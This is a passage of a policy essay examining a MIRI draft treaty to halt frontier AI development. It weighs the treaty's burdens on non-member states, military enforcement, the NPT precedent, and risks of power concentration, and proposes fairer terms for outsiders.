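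The draft treaty has no end date, so it is not a time-limited pause, and its restrictions might last for decades. But countries that joined a shorter treaty would also have to decide what to do about those that stayed out.

Under the draft, only members may own or run chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Non-members' requests to buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, face a presumption of denial. Members also need permission to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the chips in ordinary phones. Non-members could still rent monitored AI chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues note that members could stop this too.

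The treaty's inspectors would have no right to enter a non-member's territory, so members would rely on satellites, informants and other intelligence. If members found dangerous work, they could impose sanctions, freeze assets and refuse visas. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers or destroy them with military force.

Each of these burdens could reduce a real danger, but each could also protect the members' position.

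| Burden on non-members | Danger it could reduce | Advantage it could protect |
|---|---|---|
| No AI chips | Training of a dangerous model | Members' lead in selling AI services |
| No other advanced chips without permission | AI computing with ordinary hardware | Members' electronics industries |
| No chip-making machines | A chip supply that nobody monitors | Existing chipmakers' share of the market |
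| Surveillance | Secret data centres | Commercial and military spying |
| Sanctions | Refusal to stop a dangerous project | Members' bargaining power in unrelated disputes |

One test of a burden on non-members is whether it ends when the danger does. Suppose Kenya agreed to the same training limits and let inspectors into its data centres, but refused to join because it objected to a treaty run by two great powers. Refusing to sell it chips would make nobody noticeably safer. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan, which could declare itself bound and admit inspectors without joining. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so the members would need its cooperation. Kenya's claim to the same treatment is just as good, even though it has no such leverage.

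Another test is whether the countries imposing the burden have stopped too. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a worldwide halt with a "US National Project", in which the American government races ahead and takes control of AI development everywhere. They reject the project, partly because they think it carries a high risk of war. According to Carlsmith, Amodei proposed a related strategy in 2024, in which democracies would block their adversaries' access to chips, gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported them. A ban on chip exports could be part of either a halt or a race, but only in a halt would members accept roughly the same limits they impose on outsiders.

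### The use of force

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so states may use force first in self-defence. They say this force must be necessary and proportionate, and that a state using it must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. The state may not seize territory or overthrow a government.

But the draft also treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-member that trained its own version of DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download, would therefore fall under the clause that permits force. The members might well decide that an attack was unnecessary, but they would have started by presuming a dangerous intent behind a model no more capable than one already in wide use. The limit is low because better algorithms will make the same amount of computing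 more dangerous over time. That is a good reason to stop the training run early, but it gives little reason to presume that the country intends to build superintelligence.

The legal argument is also weak. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would allow a state to strike first against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an attack, and even experts may be unsure how dangerous it is. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing.

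Members could promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but a treaty cannot take away a non-member's rights, including its right to be free from attack, without its consent. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities as precedents. These cases show that powerful states sometimes carry out such attacks, but not that they are permitted to.

A strike would also put local people in danger. Scher and colleagues note that data centres are often near cities, although they expect treaty members could usually shut one down without much harm to people nearby. A technician killed in a strike might have had no more influence over her government's AI policy than a farmer in a member country.

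### What China and poorer countries have asked for

China's government has long objected to restrictions that keep other countries behind. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and called for equal rights, opportunities and rules. The United States had begun controlling chip exports to China a year earlier, without halting its own AI development.

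Amodei said that pacing AI development need not sacrifice America's lead, which gave Chinese readers a fair reason to be suspicious of his call for a slowdown. A Global Times article rejected the call, though the article was not a formal diplomatic position.

Under MIRI's draft, China would help run the treaty. This might address China's main objection but leave other countries with the same complaint about two great powers instead of one. China has presented itself as a champion of poorer countries, and in July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping them develop AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors. China might have less reason to argue on their behalf once it had a veto.

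Poorer countries have had little voice in AI governance. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body looked at seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them, while seven countries took part in all of them.

These complaints are about access to AI and a say in its rules, so we can't infer from them whether poorer countries would accept a pause. A government might want AI tutors and medical advice for its citizens and still welcome a halt to more dangerous models, especially if existing models remained available. But nobody should assume that it would support a pause, or that it wants the same exceptions as the United States and China.

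### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the best-known example of a treaty with unequal limits. It came into force in 1970 and has 191 members. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members gave up the right to make or acquire such weapons and agreed to inspections of their nuclear facilities.

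In return, they were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty also committed its members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The promise of access has partly come true. Many countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine or research, though suppliers have placed extra restrictions on the equipment most useful for making a bomb. The record on disarmament is worse. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five states still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect, and China is building more. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state that has them has joined it.

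The non-nuclear states also gave up a source of leverage, since they can no longer threaten to let the NPT expire. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, as part of a package that included a promise to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty the next year, but it has never come into force.

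India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, described the system in 1998 as "nuclear apartheid". North Korea joined, withdrew and then tested a bomb, and the Security Council imposed sanctions on it. In 2008, by contrast, the main supplier countries agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology without requiring inspections of all its nuclear facilities, a condition they still applied to most other buyers. India thus gained much of what other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get.

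An unfair treaty can still make people safer, including people in the countries it treats unfairly. Without the NPT, more states would probably have nuclear weapons. But the exception for India shows that the strategic interests of powerful countries can determine which outsiders bear a burden.

MIRI's draft is fairer than the NPT in one important way, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limit as everyone else. It is less generous in another way, because none of its articles requires members to supply other countries with chips or models, though its preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI.

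### Does restraint concentrate power?

Carlsmith supports efforts to restrain AI development but worries that an international system for doing so could put too much power in too few hands. A national regulator can stop a dangerous project without controlling the technology. America's aviation regulator, for example, certifies planes without building them.

This separation is harder to maintain between rival countries. To decide whether a new model is safe, inspectors may have to study how its developer made it. American officials will expect inspectors who might work for China to pass on the developer's secrets, and Chinese officials will have the same fear about inspectors who might work for the United States. The two countries could share their secrets, but the one in the lead would probably refuse. They could instead combine their work in a single project, or one country could become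 strong enough to impose its rules on the rest. Either arrangement would give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

Enforcement raises a similar problem. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but a few researchers can work on better algorithms almost anywhere. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was doing so would require surveillance that would be frightening in itself.

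Scher and colleagues reply that unrestrained development threatens freedom more. They fear that a private company will build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Carlsmith also accepts that a delay could give societies time to build better checks on power. Even a government that did not fear losing control of AI might welcome a treaty that stopped a rival from using AI to gain military supremacy.

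These are serious replies, but the case is less one-sided than Scher and colleagues suggest. In their earlier paper, Barnett and Scher rated the risk of permanent authoritarian rule or some other lasting bad outcome as medium under both a worldwide halt and lightly regulated development. They doubted that light regulation would last, so its rating may understate the risk of choosing it. The ratings are two researchers' judgement, but it is significant that both favour a halt and still found no clear advantage for it on this risk.

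Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council made up at first of the United States and China would govern the treaty by consensus. Either country could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own territory, which no other member could do. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model these inspections, a member's request for an inspection instead goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it.

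The council would also review any use of force. If the United States bombed a data centre in a non-member state, the council could not rule against the United States unless the American representative agreed. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can respond quickly, which is sensible when AI may change within weeks. But members could let a few states make urgent decisions and still have states that took no part in an attack review it.

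### Terms that outsiders could accept

It is easier to justify burdening outsiders if any country can join the treaty on the same terms as the founders. That offer is worth less if the founders can change the terms alone. In MIRI's draft treaty, the two countries on the council could amend the treaty for every member, whereas under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the members that accept it. A pause treaty might need a faster way to change its technical limits, but it could still require the founders to get wider agreement before adding new burdens. A country that distrusts the founders should be able to accept the limits and inspections without joining, as outsiders could under the Montreal Protocol.

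Members should also commit in the treaty to sharing AI's benefits. They could guarantee access to existing medical and educational models, and pay for secure computing centres in countries that could not afford them. The Montreal Protocol's fund has a committee with equal numbers of seats for richer and poorer members, so recipient countries help decide how to spend the money. Members should not withhold medical tools from a non-member to make it sign, since this would harm patients without making any AI model safer.

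Equal limits have to include equal inspection, or the strongest countries will be best able to cheat. Exemptions should also apply equally. If American and Chinese armed forces could keep training frontier models in secret, other governments would have good reason to think the treaty mainly protected a military lead.

An end date prevents members from keeping a temporary burden on outsiders just because they cannot agree to lift it, which could happen in a council that acts only by consensus. It also makes many of the burdens unnecessary, because outsiders would have little time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance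 about every eight months. At that rate, an outsider could match the leaders' paused systems within a year only if it already had about 35 per cent of their computing power.

Very few developers outside the United States and China are likely to have that much. An outsider could also buy more chips or use AI to improve its algorithms faster. Members of a one-year treaty might therefore reasonably restrict large sales of AI chips and watch the biggest data centres abroad. They would have little reason to stop a hospital in Kenya from buying a few chips.
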